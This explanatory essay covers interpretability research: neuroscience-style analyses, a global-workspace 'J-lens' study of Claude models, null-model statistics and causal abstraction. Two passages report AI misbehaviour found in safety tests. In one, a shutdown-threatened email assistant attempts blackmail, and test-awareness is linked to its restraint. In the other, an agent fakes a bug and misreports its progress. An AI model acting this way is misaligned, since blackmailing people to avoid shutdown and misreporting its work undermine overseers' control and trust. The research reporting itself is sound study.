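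Other analyses also found structure, some of it real. An algorithm sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, although physically there is only one type. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between areas correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some of these matched the clock that times the chip's steps and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. No one could have learned from these results that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

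Jonas and Kording give several reasons for the failure. Starting a game involves many operations, so a lesion that prevents it reveals little about which operation the damaged transistor performs. The analyses were not designed to find parts made of smaller parts. Jonas and Kording had also deliberately set aside what they knew about computers. They say they could otherwise have searched for adders, preferably while the chip repeated a single arithmetic operation.

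### What better access does and does not solve

Models have large practical advantages over brains as objects of study. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah lists six:

- Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise.
- They have all the connections and also their strengths, which even a complete wiring map of a brain would lack.
- Networks reuse the same weights in many places, so there are fewer distinct neurons to study. By his count, the early visual layers of one image network have about 1,000, compared with about 150 million in the corresponding area of a human brain.
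- Researchers can adjust an image step by step until it strongly activates a neuron, which shows what causes the neuron to respond.
- They can remove a neuron, set its value or edit a single connection.
- Everyone can study exactly the same network, and it does not change or die.

These advantages let circuit researchers run experiments in an afternoon that would take a neuroscientist years. But Jonas and Kording already had most of them. They could record every transistor, knew the complete wiring, could disable any part without touching its neighbours, and could rerun the same chip as often as they liked. Their analyses still failed, so lack of access to the system can't have been the main problem.

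Control over the input helps more, because a researcher studying a language model can write prompts that differ in a single respect. Jonas and Kording used only three complicated programs, partly to imitate the constraints on animal experiments. Wang and colleagues' three-name prompts, by contrast, remove only the repetition, which comes close to running one arithmetic operation over and over on the chip. Varying one property while holding others fixed also answers much of the objection from tuning curves. The language localizer uses little of this control, because its sentences and lists of non-words differ in grammar, meaning, word frequency and how predictable the next token is.

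Ablations may also be more informative in a model than on the chip. Disabling a single transistor stopped all three games in 44 per cent of cases, so almost any random group of transistors would contain a vital one. Disabling a random 1 per cent of units hardly affected most of the language models, which makes it meaningful that disabling the selected 1 per cent did so much harm.

Access to a network's internals does not give researchers the idea of an adder. Olah concedes a version of this point in the same essay, writing that researchers do not know the range of functions a neuron might plausibly have, so they can't list a few hypotheses and design an experiment to choose between them. He instead proposes adjusting the input until the neuron responds strongly, which suggests hypotheses nobody had thought of. This technique works better for images, whose pixels can change gradually, than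 for text, which consists of separate tokens.

Another response is to use artificial systems to test neuroscience's methods, rather than borrowing those methods to study artificial systems. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard analyses quickly identify what they are looking for, and should check them on artificial networks first. Jonas and Kording propose testing them on processors, because engineers already know how processors work. Circuit researchers similarly test their own methods on compiled transformers.

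### Borrowing explanations instead of experiments

Vilas and colleagues want interpretability researchers to take something more general than experiments from cognitive neuroscience. They start by defining a mechanism as a set of parts, what the parts do, and how they are arranged in space and time to produce the behaviour. They cite Poldrack's work as one reason neuroscientists came to want more than a list of the parts that matter.

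"Searching for Circuits in Large Language Models: The Need for Hypotheses and the Use of Neuroscience" mainly proposes letting Marr's levels of explanation constrain one another. A description of the task suggests which operations to look for, and the available components limit which operations are plausible. This also gives researchers a way to choose their units. Scientists who study speech had long supposed that listeners must first cut a continuous stream of sound into pieces. They learned more about how the brain does this by studying rhythms in the activity of large groups of neurons than by studying the wiring between individual cells. They preferred that level of description because it matched the operation better, not because it was finer or had been used in earlier studies.

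The language localizer starts from a much vaguer description, because "language" is not an operation, and a set of units that responds to it could be doing many different things. A researcher following Vilas and colleagues' approach would first divide the task into steps, such as finding the subject of a sentence, keeping track of whether it is singular or plural, and choosing a verb to match. Each step could then have its own contrasting prompts and predicted effects.

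Brain imaging offers limited help in dividing language processing into parts such as grammar and word meaning. Hanna and colleagues describe the human language network as responding about equally to both, without separate regions for each. Some neuroscientists also dispute how much researchers can conclude from selective responses in brain scans. Linguists have more detailed proposals about the steps in grammatical agreement and pronoun interpretation, and a circuit search could test these without assuming that language processing is divided the same way in the model as in the brain.

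## The global workspace: a theory of the mind used to guide a search

Unlike a linguist's proposal about grammatical agreement, which specifies the steps of one task, some theories from neuroscience describe how a certain kind of information behaves in any task. Researchers can use these theories to decide what sort of representation to look for. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic did this with global workspace theory, an account of why people can describe and reason about some of what their brains process but not the rest. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they reported that Claude models have a small set of representations with a similar role, which they called the J-space.

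Anthropic also published three invited responses, as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory. Another is by Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems. The third is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and repeated some of the experiments on a different model.

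### The theory and the five properties

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the idea of a global workspace. On his account, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for recognising faces or keeping balance, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters the workspace, a shared store that all the processors can read. The store holds very little, so pieces of information compete for a place in it.

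Dehaene, Naccache and the biologist Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that neurons with long-range connections share information between brain regions. Part of their evidence is an effect called ignition. About a quarter of a second after a person sees a stimulus strong enough to notice, activity rises abruptly and spreads across the brain. A slightly weaker stimulus causes only local activity, which soon dies away.

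"Accessible" here means available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action. Whether that is enough for subjective experience is a separate dispute, on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position. They drew five properties from the theory and from related research on conscious access:

- **Report:** the model can put the content into words when asked.
- **Deliberate control:** an instruction can make the content appear or fade.
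- **Internal reasoning:** the content serves as an unspoken step on the way to an answer.
- **Flexible use:** many different operations can work on the same representation.
- **Selectivity:** routine processing goes on without it.

The researchers searched for representations with the first property, then tested whether these also had the other four. The order matters because a search for representations linked to words will obviously find some that influence what the model reports. It was much less obvious that the same representations would carry the intermediate steps of a calculation, or that the model could continue a paragraph without them.

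### How the Jacobian lens works

To find these representations, the researchers asked how a small change in the residual stream would affect the words the model might produce later. Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. If an experimenter nudges it by a tiny amount δ, the final residual stream at the same or a later position t′ changes by approximately

change in h(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] · δ

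The term in square brackets is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes with respect to one number in the earlier vector.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the general meaning of a direction with its use in that prompt. Suppose that in three prompts out of four, a nudge along some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1. In the fourth, which asks how many legs a spider has, the same nudge raises the logit of "eight" by 2 and leaves "spider" alone. The average effect is 0.75 on "spider" and 0.5 on "eight", so averaging brings out the word that the direction usually makes the model more likely to say. The researchers therefore averaged over a thousand prompts and over all pairs of positions:

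J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The model already has an output matrix, W, that converts the final residual stream into logits. Multiplying the two gives W·J(ℓ), which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction in the residual stream at layer ℓ, called a J-lens vector. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

scores = W · norm(J(ℓ) · h)

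where norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly. This works if every layer uses the same coordinates, but can mislead if the coordinates differ. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the output matrix uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "ant". The later layers, on average, swap the two numbers. If an early activation is (1, 3), the logit lens gives "ant" the higher score. J turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), so the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, correctly gives "spider" the higher score.

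The J-space is the set of points formed by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, each multiplied by a positive number or zero. Without this limit, the J-space would generally include every possible activation, because there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions. In two dimensions, with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) and a limit of one vector, the J-space is three rays from the origin. The nearest point in it to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). The same neurons carry both the J-space part of an activation and the remainder, so the J-space isn't a separate compartment of the model.

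The researchers test what a J-lens vector does by swapping concepts. They measure how much of each of two J-lens vectors an activation contains, then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

### Report, control and reasoning

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens just before the answer. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made the model say "Rugby". The method nearly guarantees this result, so they ran a harder comparison. They measured the model's representation of a concept without using the lens, by recording its activation just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then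 split this representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

To test deliberate control, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared in the lens, although the model wrote nothing about fruit. When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven". Some of this is priming, because naming the target without any instruction had almost the same effect. Telling the model not to think about a topic hardly reduced the topic's presence, as with people who try not to think of a white bear, but telling it that the topic was irrelevant did reduce it.

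Another test gives better evidence of control. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" became much stronger in the lens, but a separate measure of the programming language, taken outside the J-space, barely changed. Real Python code changed that measure a great deal. The instruction had apparently added a label without changing how the model represented the code.

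The simplest example of internal reasoning is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the middle layers although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model changes the answer to "6". Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

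Nanda considers the less interesting possibility that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" overlap, or share a general direction for Frenchness, so that changing the country directly changes the capital too. If so, swapping the intermediate concept should work at the same layers as swapping the answer. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer.

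To test flexible use, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded and none of the number swaps did. This is strong evidence of flexible use for countries, but weak evidence that it holds in general. The number swaps may have failed because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or represents them in directions that don't match the words for them.

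### Tasks that bypass the J-space

The selectivity test is more distinctive because it requires an intervention to have no effect on some tasks. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage that never named its language, followed by one of several questions or instructions. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Normal response | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
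| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so reading the lens alone would not show whether the model was using it.

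Redundancy might explain part of the result. The swap left the passage's own tokens unchanged, and a model continuing a Spanish text can take the language from any of them. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers used the line-length count as another example of automatic processing, and swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position. This changed the model's answer when they asked for the length of a line, but not where it started a new line. However, number words were almost absent from the lens while the model was only continuing the text, so there was little to swap. The experiment shows that the count enters the J-space when the model is asked for it, but is weaker evidence of what a swap would do if the count were already there while the model continued the text.

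The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a band of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens already among the intact model's ten most likely outputs, so that they wouldn't simply prevent the model from giving its answer. With the heaviest suppression, accuracy fell from near the maximum to near zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider. Performance was almost unaffected on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage, but fell below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarising and writing sonnets. On school mathematics problems, the damage was much smaller when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

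It is harder to say whether these results match the theory's division between automatic and deliberate processing. The multiple-choice test and TriviaQA, a quiz with free-form answers, both depend heavily on stored facts, yet performance fell sharply only on TriviaQA. It is easy to explain this difference after seeing the scores, for example by saying that choosing an answer is automatic and producing one is not. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that does not depend on the J-space. That would make it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space, so no experiment could test the claim. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict whether the model will need the J-space for any given task.

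A smaller experiment comes closer to a real prediction. Psychologists sometimes ask people to avoid a word that something has just brought to mind. People can say the word without awareness, but avoiding it seems to require conscious access. The researchers wrote sentences that imply a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country or a different one, and ablated the J-lens vector for "France".

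| Layers ablated (as a percentage of depth) | Asked to name the implied concept | Asked to name something else |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the workspace, 38–54 | almost no change | failures rise about fivefold |
| Late in the workspace, 75–92 | names it less often | names it even less often than before |

The experiment used 63 items on which the intact model reliably did both tasks. Ablating a different concept of the same type equally strongly had a much smaller effect on avoidance. So the early representation seems to help the model avoid saying a word, while the late one helps it say that word. If the early ablation had simply made the task harder or removed the idea of France, the model should have become worse at naming too.

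Ablation is less conclusive when the model writes a long answer. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as it read. When the researchers ablated these and related vectors, the model stated that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs instead of 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Nanda thinks suspicion of a test probably did restrain the model, but points out that the ablation may stop it from writing words such as "test", and that whatever it writes early in its reasoning affects what it does later.

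### Capacity, ignition and broadcasting

The researchers looked for structural as well as behavioural signs of a workspace. The J-lens gives meaningful words only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. Before that the readings are mostly noise, and afterwards they mainly predict the next token. Between those points, a typical activation contains about 25 J-lens vectors at above-chance levels, which together account for at most 10 per cent of the variance.

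The figure of 25 is well above the usual estimates of three or four items for human working memory, but several vectors can belong to one idea. After reading just the word "shark", the model had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" active as well. When the researchers gave it lists of unrelated words, only about six of those words were present at any time across all the workspace layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When a list of animals changed to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the contents may be best understood as one state of mind rather than dozens of separate items. Butlin and colleagues are more cautious about any such count, because the lens can miss concepts that have no single-token name.

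In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown ignition in the J-space. They proposed giving the model inputs of graded strength and looking for a sudden switch. The researchers then ran a version of this test, replacing a country's name with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and gradually varying the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. In layers from about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country and then jumped to that for the other.

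This matches part of the theory well, but it isn't specific to the J-space. The rest of the activation also came to favour one country or the other, though slightly later and less sharply. Gurnee and colleagues mention that Janiak and colleagues had earlier found similar jumps in the middle layers of language models, in work that wasn't about a workspace. A model that has to settle on one meaning for an ambiguous input might well behave this way even without a workspace.

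Competition was also weaker than the comparison with humans would suggest. The model could concentrate on fruit and farm animals together with no sign that one excluded the other. When it did arithmetic while concentrating on fruit, the answer ranked near the top of the lens output in 72 per cent of trials, compared with 95 per cent for arithmetic alone.

The last structural claim is about broadcasting, the sharing of workspace contents with many processes. MLP layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. The researchers also found a small group of attention heads that copy J-lens vectors between positions unusually faithfully. When they ablated these heads, the rate at which the model could report a concept inserted into its activations fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Ablating the same number of other heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate.

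Butlin and colleagues see a problem with the first of these results. The J-lens selects directions because they have large effects on later outputs, so one should expect them to have large effects inside the model too, even if each has its effects in its own way. They distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

1. Some representations are available for report and reasoning.
2. These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
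3. The stream is a workspace in the full sense of the theory, connecting specialised modules and broadcasting to all of them.

Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for the first claim strong. They see suggestive signs of the second, including the copying heads, but the scores for those heads are averages, and each head might carry only part of the J-space. The third claim requires modules, which the researchers did not look for and a transformer may not have. Butlin and colleagues don't object to the name "global workspace", but they want readers to know which claim the experiments support.

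A transformer also lacks the feedback loops that keep information active in a brain. Within one pass, information only moves forward through the layers. Dehaene and Naccache think this difference is important, but they allow that successive layers may partly serve the same function as a loop, and that the model can also read back the tokens it has written.

### A second model and better lenses

Nanda and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts instead of a thousand. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, though the individual results are mixed. Swapping concepts changed the model's reports in the expected direction, but weakly. Telling the model to concentrate on something had a moderate effect. Experiments on intermediate concepts in several languages and on misspelled words worked. Those on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, and Nanda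 thinks this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a less capable model.

The result for questions with an unspoken intermediate step is more troubling. In Qwen, swapping the answer consistently worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, as one would expect if the vectors for "France" and "Paris" were closely related. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The replication supports the more general claim that the lens finds meaningful concepts in a model from another company, but it does not support the result in Claude that he found among the most persuasive.

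Many of the lens's failures come from its vocabulary, which is limited to single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude, so the lens shows only "black". In the original paper, Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this with a "template lens", which finds a direction for a whole word by averaging activations from passages where that word would come next. When they used these directions to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model's answer changed from Russian to German. The swap did not work with the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the names. But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early and skips the intermediate steps, because it learns which words are about to appear.

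In October, *The J++ Lens* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) addressed a different weakness of the J-lens, which gives every position in its prompts equal weight although some contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly serve to discard the bad groups. It also filters out meaningless tokens and changes how derivatives pass backwards through the model, an improvement taken from another variant, the R-lens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it in place of the original. It finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, but testing the workspace claim would require repeating the experiments on selectivity and avoidance with it. If the J-space is a rough approximation to a real workspace, a better lens should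 make the contrast between tasks sharper.

### What the theory added

Researchers could have found "spider" without a theory of consciousness. Earlier work had already used the logit lens to read intermediate concepts from middle layers and change a model's answers. Nanda also gives a reason to expect such representations that doesn't rely on neuroscience. A model that reasons through several steps in one pass must store the intermediate results somewhere, and if many circuits produce and use the same concept, it is efficient for them to represent it with the same direction.

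The theory seems to have influenced the design of the lens. Neuroscientists have long used a person's ability to report something as the main sign of conscious access. Applying this criterion to a model means looking for what the model could output in some later context, which calls for averaging over many prompts and including future tokens. Nanda notes that a version of the lens restricted to the current token was only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's numerical comparisons. However, a researcher interested only in better readings might have tried the same design, and the technique also builds on earlier uses of averaged Jacobians.

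The theory's larger contribution was to suggest experiments that researchers looking only for intermediate results would have had no reason to run. Someone looking for the step between "spins webs" and "8" could stop once the swap changed the answer. The theory gave the researchers a reason to look for tasks in which the model uses the same information but the swap should do nothing. It also led to the tests of capacity, ambiguous inputs and avoidance, some of which Dehaene and Naccache proposed after reading a draft. At their suggestion, the researchers also tried a task in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space hurt performance when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

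Dehaene and Naccache argue that rival theories of consciousness offer fewer concrete guidelines about what to look for. They are not neutral, since they are defending their own theory, but the list of experiments partly supports them. One rival theory holds that a state is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. It is unclear which vectors in a model would count as such a representation, whereas "available for report" translates fairly directly into a derivative.

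On the workspace account, the model reasons silently with representations of things it could say. From this, the researchers also predicted that training the model on what it would say if interrupted would change what it does when nobody interrupts. They trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when asked to pause in the middle of a task. On a test where an agent had faked a software bug and had to report its progress, without any request to reflect, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 J-lens vectors for words such as "honestly" and "ethical" brought it back to 0.22. The ablation supports the account, but Nanda thinks various other theories could have motivated the same training.

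He also warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations that come after the results. This applies most to the structural comparisons. The researchers kept the analogy despite a capacity several times the usual human estimate, a lack of feedback loops, and no evidence for modules. They are open about all three, but it is hard to say what finding would have counted against a workspace. The tests of selectivity and avoidance are more convincing because they could easily have failed.

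### Variables without a circuit

Nanda separates methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and places the J-lens in the first group. For the question about the spider, the lens shows that the model represents "spider", and the swap shows that its answer depends on that representation. Neither identifies the heads and MLPs that get from "spins webs" to "spider" or those that turn "ant" into "6", and a circuit would have to include both sets. Gurnee and colleagues say that they do not know what makes a representation enter the J-space.

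The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be active whether the model is computing how many legs a spider has or processing a text about eight spiders. The heads that copy J-lens vectors are real components, but the researchers chose them for how they act on the vocabulary in general, not for their role in any particular computation.

The lens can narrow down a circuit search. When Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reaches the top of the lens about 71 per cent of the way through the model, 42 follows about 8 per cent later, and 49 comes only near the end. Patching experiments confirmed that these depths matter for the answer. A researcher now knows which layers to search between for the doubling of 21, and which contrasting prompts would change 21 while keeping the rest of the sum the same. But the order of the results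 doesn't show whether the model adds by rotating angles, looks up pairs of digits, or does something else.

In Qwen, Nanda and his colleagues found what may be variables that represent an operation rather than a result. Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens after ambiguous text, such as a line of verse that looked like prose until it broke off. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to notice puns or continue a rhyme. Nanda considers this early evidence that the lens can sometimes reveal which procedure a model is running. If he is right, researchers could use these tokens to decide where to search for the procedure, but they would still have to find the components that carry it out.

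## Random networks and rival circuits: how strong the evidence is

A search can return a convincing result even when there is nothing to find. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations.

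*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells this experiment as a warning to people who study neural networks. The false result came from not correcting for multiple comparisons. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. If researchers count a result as significant when chance would produce it less than one time in twenty, testing 10,000 volumes of pure noise will give them about 500 false positives. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to one in 200,000. Circuit researchers also test thousands of heads, neurons or features at a time.

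### An untrained network that seems to recognise sentiment

The paper's counterpart to the salmon is BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens. They then found the directions in which these averages varied most and tested whether each direction correlated with how positive the review was. Quite a few did at the 5% significance level. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, also did better than one would expect on an untrained network.

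The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant with it. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than chance. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 randomly initialised copies, no trained layer did reliably better than the random ones, though the later layers seemed to be trending that way.

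A likely reason is that random layers scramble their input without destroying the information in it. A review containing "dreadful" still produces a different average from one containing "delightful", and the probe can learn the difference. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents the word.

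The random copies are an example of a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question. Researchers run the same analysis on the real network and on B null models, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 random networks can be enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05 if none matches the trained one, because p is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

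The choice of null model determines what a comparison measures. In another experiment, the researchers tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. They randomised the layers but kept the trained token vectors, so the comparison measured only what the trained layers add. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the model, while the trained layers improved it slightly. The trained layers therefore seem to add some spatial information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

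### Two circuits for the same behaviour

Circuit researchers rely mainly on interventions, which avoid part of this problem because they test whether a component affects the output, not just whether it contains information. But an intervention can support one circuit without ruling out others. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations allow only one value for it. For circuits, the question is whether researchers' tests allow only one explanation.

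A small invented network shows how they can fail to. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the network has four hidden neurons:

- a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- d = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is a + b + c − 2d, and the network answers 1 if this is above 0.5.

| Inputs | a | b | c | d | a + b | c − 2d | Full network |
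|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network gets every answer right if a researcher keeps only neurons a and b and sets the other two to zero, or keeps only c and d instead. The two circuits use different algorithms. The circuit with a and b checks whether the first input is on without the second, or the second without the first. The circuit with c and d checks whether at least one input is on and rules out the case where both are. Both circuits have two neurons, so a preference for the smaller circuit does not help choose between them.

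The same neuron can also be read in more than one way. Neuron c takes the values 0, 1 and 2. With a threshold between 0 and 1, the researcher would read c as "at least one input is on", and with a threshold between 1 and 2, as "both inputs are on". Only the first reading explains the output here, but in a deeper network several combinations of readings may explain it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted rival circuits in networks small enough to check exhaustively. In a network that had learned XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time on their own. They also labelled the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

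They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could correspond to the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

These totals overstate the number of distinct explanations. The network has only 18 connections, so many of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and some may be another circuit plus a connection that does nothing. XOR is also an easy test, because a circuit needs to get only four cases right, apart from some added noise. Still, no network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median number of matches for an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700.

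Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the improvement levelled off after four gates. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which use the same components for many tasks, are less ambiguous than a network trained only on XOR. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They could not count circuits in anything as large as a language model, but the interchangeable circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted from Pythia models suggest that language models are still ambiguous.

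### Swapping values and predicting the answer

More demanding interventions can settle the XOR example. If the network runs on the inputs 0 and 1, but d is given the value it has when both inputs are 1, the output becomes 0 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the answer changes from 1 to 0. This contradicts the account that has only a and b, which predicts no change. If the network runs on 1 and 1, but a is given its value from 1 and 0, the output becomes 1 + 0 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the answer changes from 0 to 1. This contradicts the account that has only c and d. An account that includes both routes predicts both changes.

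A swap like this is called an interchange intervention. Millière and Buckner note that it is much the same as activation patching, and that researchers use the names inconsistently. To test an algorithm, researchers first write it down, then make the corresponding swap in both the algorithm and the network. The network has to give the same answer as the algorithm, which is a harder test to meet than just getting worse when something is missing. Prakash and colleagues' experiment on beliefs was a test of this kind.

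The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to answer an old philosophical question, which is what it takes for a physical system such as a brain to carry out an algorithm. An early answer was that one can pair the system's states with the algorithm's states so that they change in step. Critics argued that this made the claim trivial, because someone who is free to choose the pairing can find one for almost any system. Geiger and colleagues require the two to match under interventions as well:

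τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω maps an intervention i on the network to the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Running the network under i and then translating the result must give the same outcome as running the algorithm under ω(i).

One of their examples is an algorithm that takes four inputs. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then answers "yes" if the two results agree. They match it to a small network in which two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both neurons output zero when the first two inputs are equal, so together they can represent the first check.

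Suppose the inputs are 4, 4, 7 and 2. The first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is "no". In another run, the inputs are 9, 6, 1 and 1, and the two neurons have the values 3 and 0. An experimenter copies these values into the first run. The algorithm now has two unequal pairs, so it predicts "yes", and the network should change its answer too. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree on 90 swaps out of 100, the accuracy is 0.9.

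### When the translation does the work

An intermediate result in a language model is rarely confined to two neurons, so researchers use distributed alignment search to learn where the algorithm's variables are. The method rotates the activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates between two runs, and rotates back. It adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

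A rotation can only mix the existing numbers in fixed proportions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then match any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
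- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof depends on the translation itself performing the algorithm's computation. Every input produces a distinct activation, so the translation can map each activation to the value the algorithm would have computed for that input. After the swap, it can supply an activation that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. In that case, a perfect score is no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

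The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that randomly initialised transformers almost certainly keep their inputs distinct, if rounding is ignored. They acknowledge that the assumption about outputs can fail in theory, though in practice language models seem able to produce every token. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable translation exists, but a researcher might not be able to find it.

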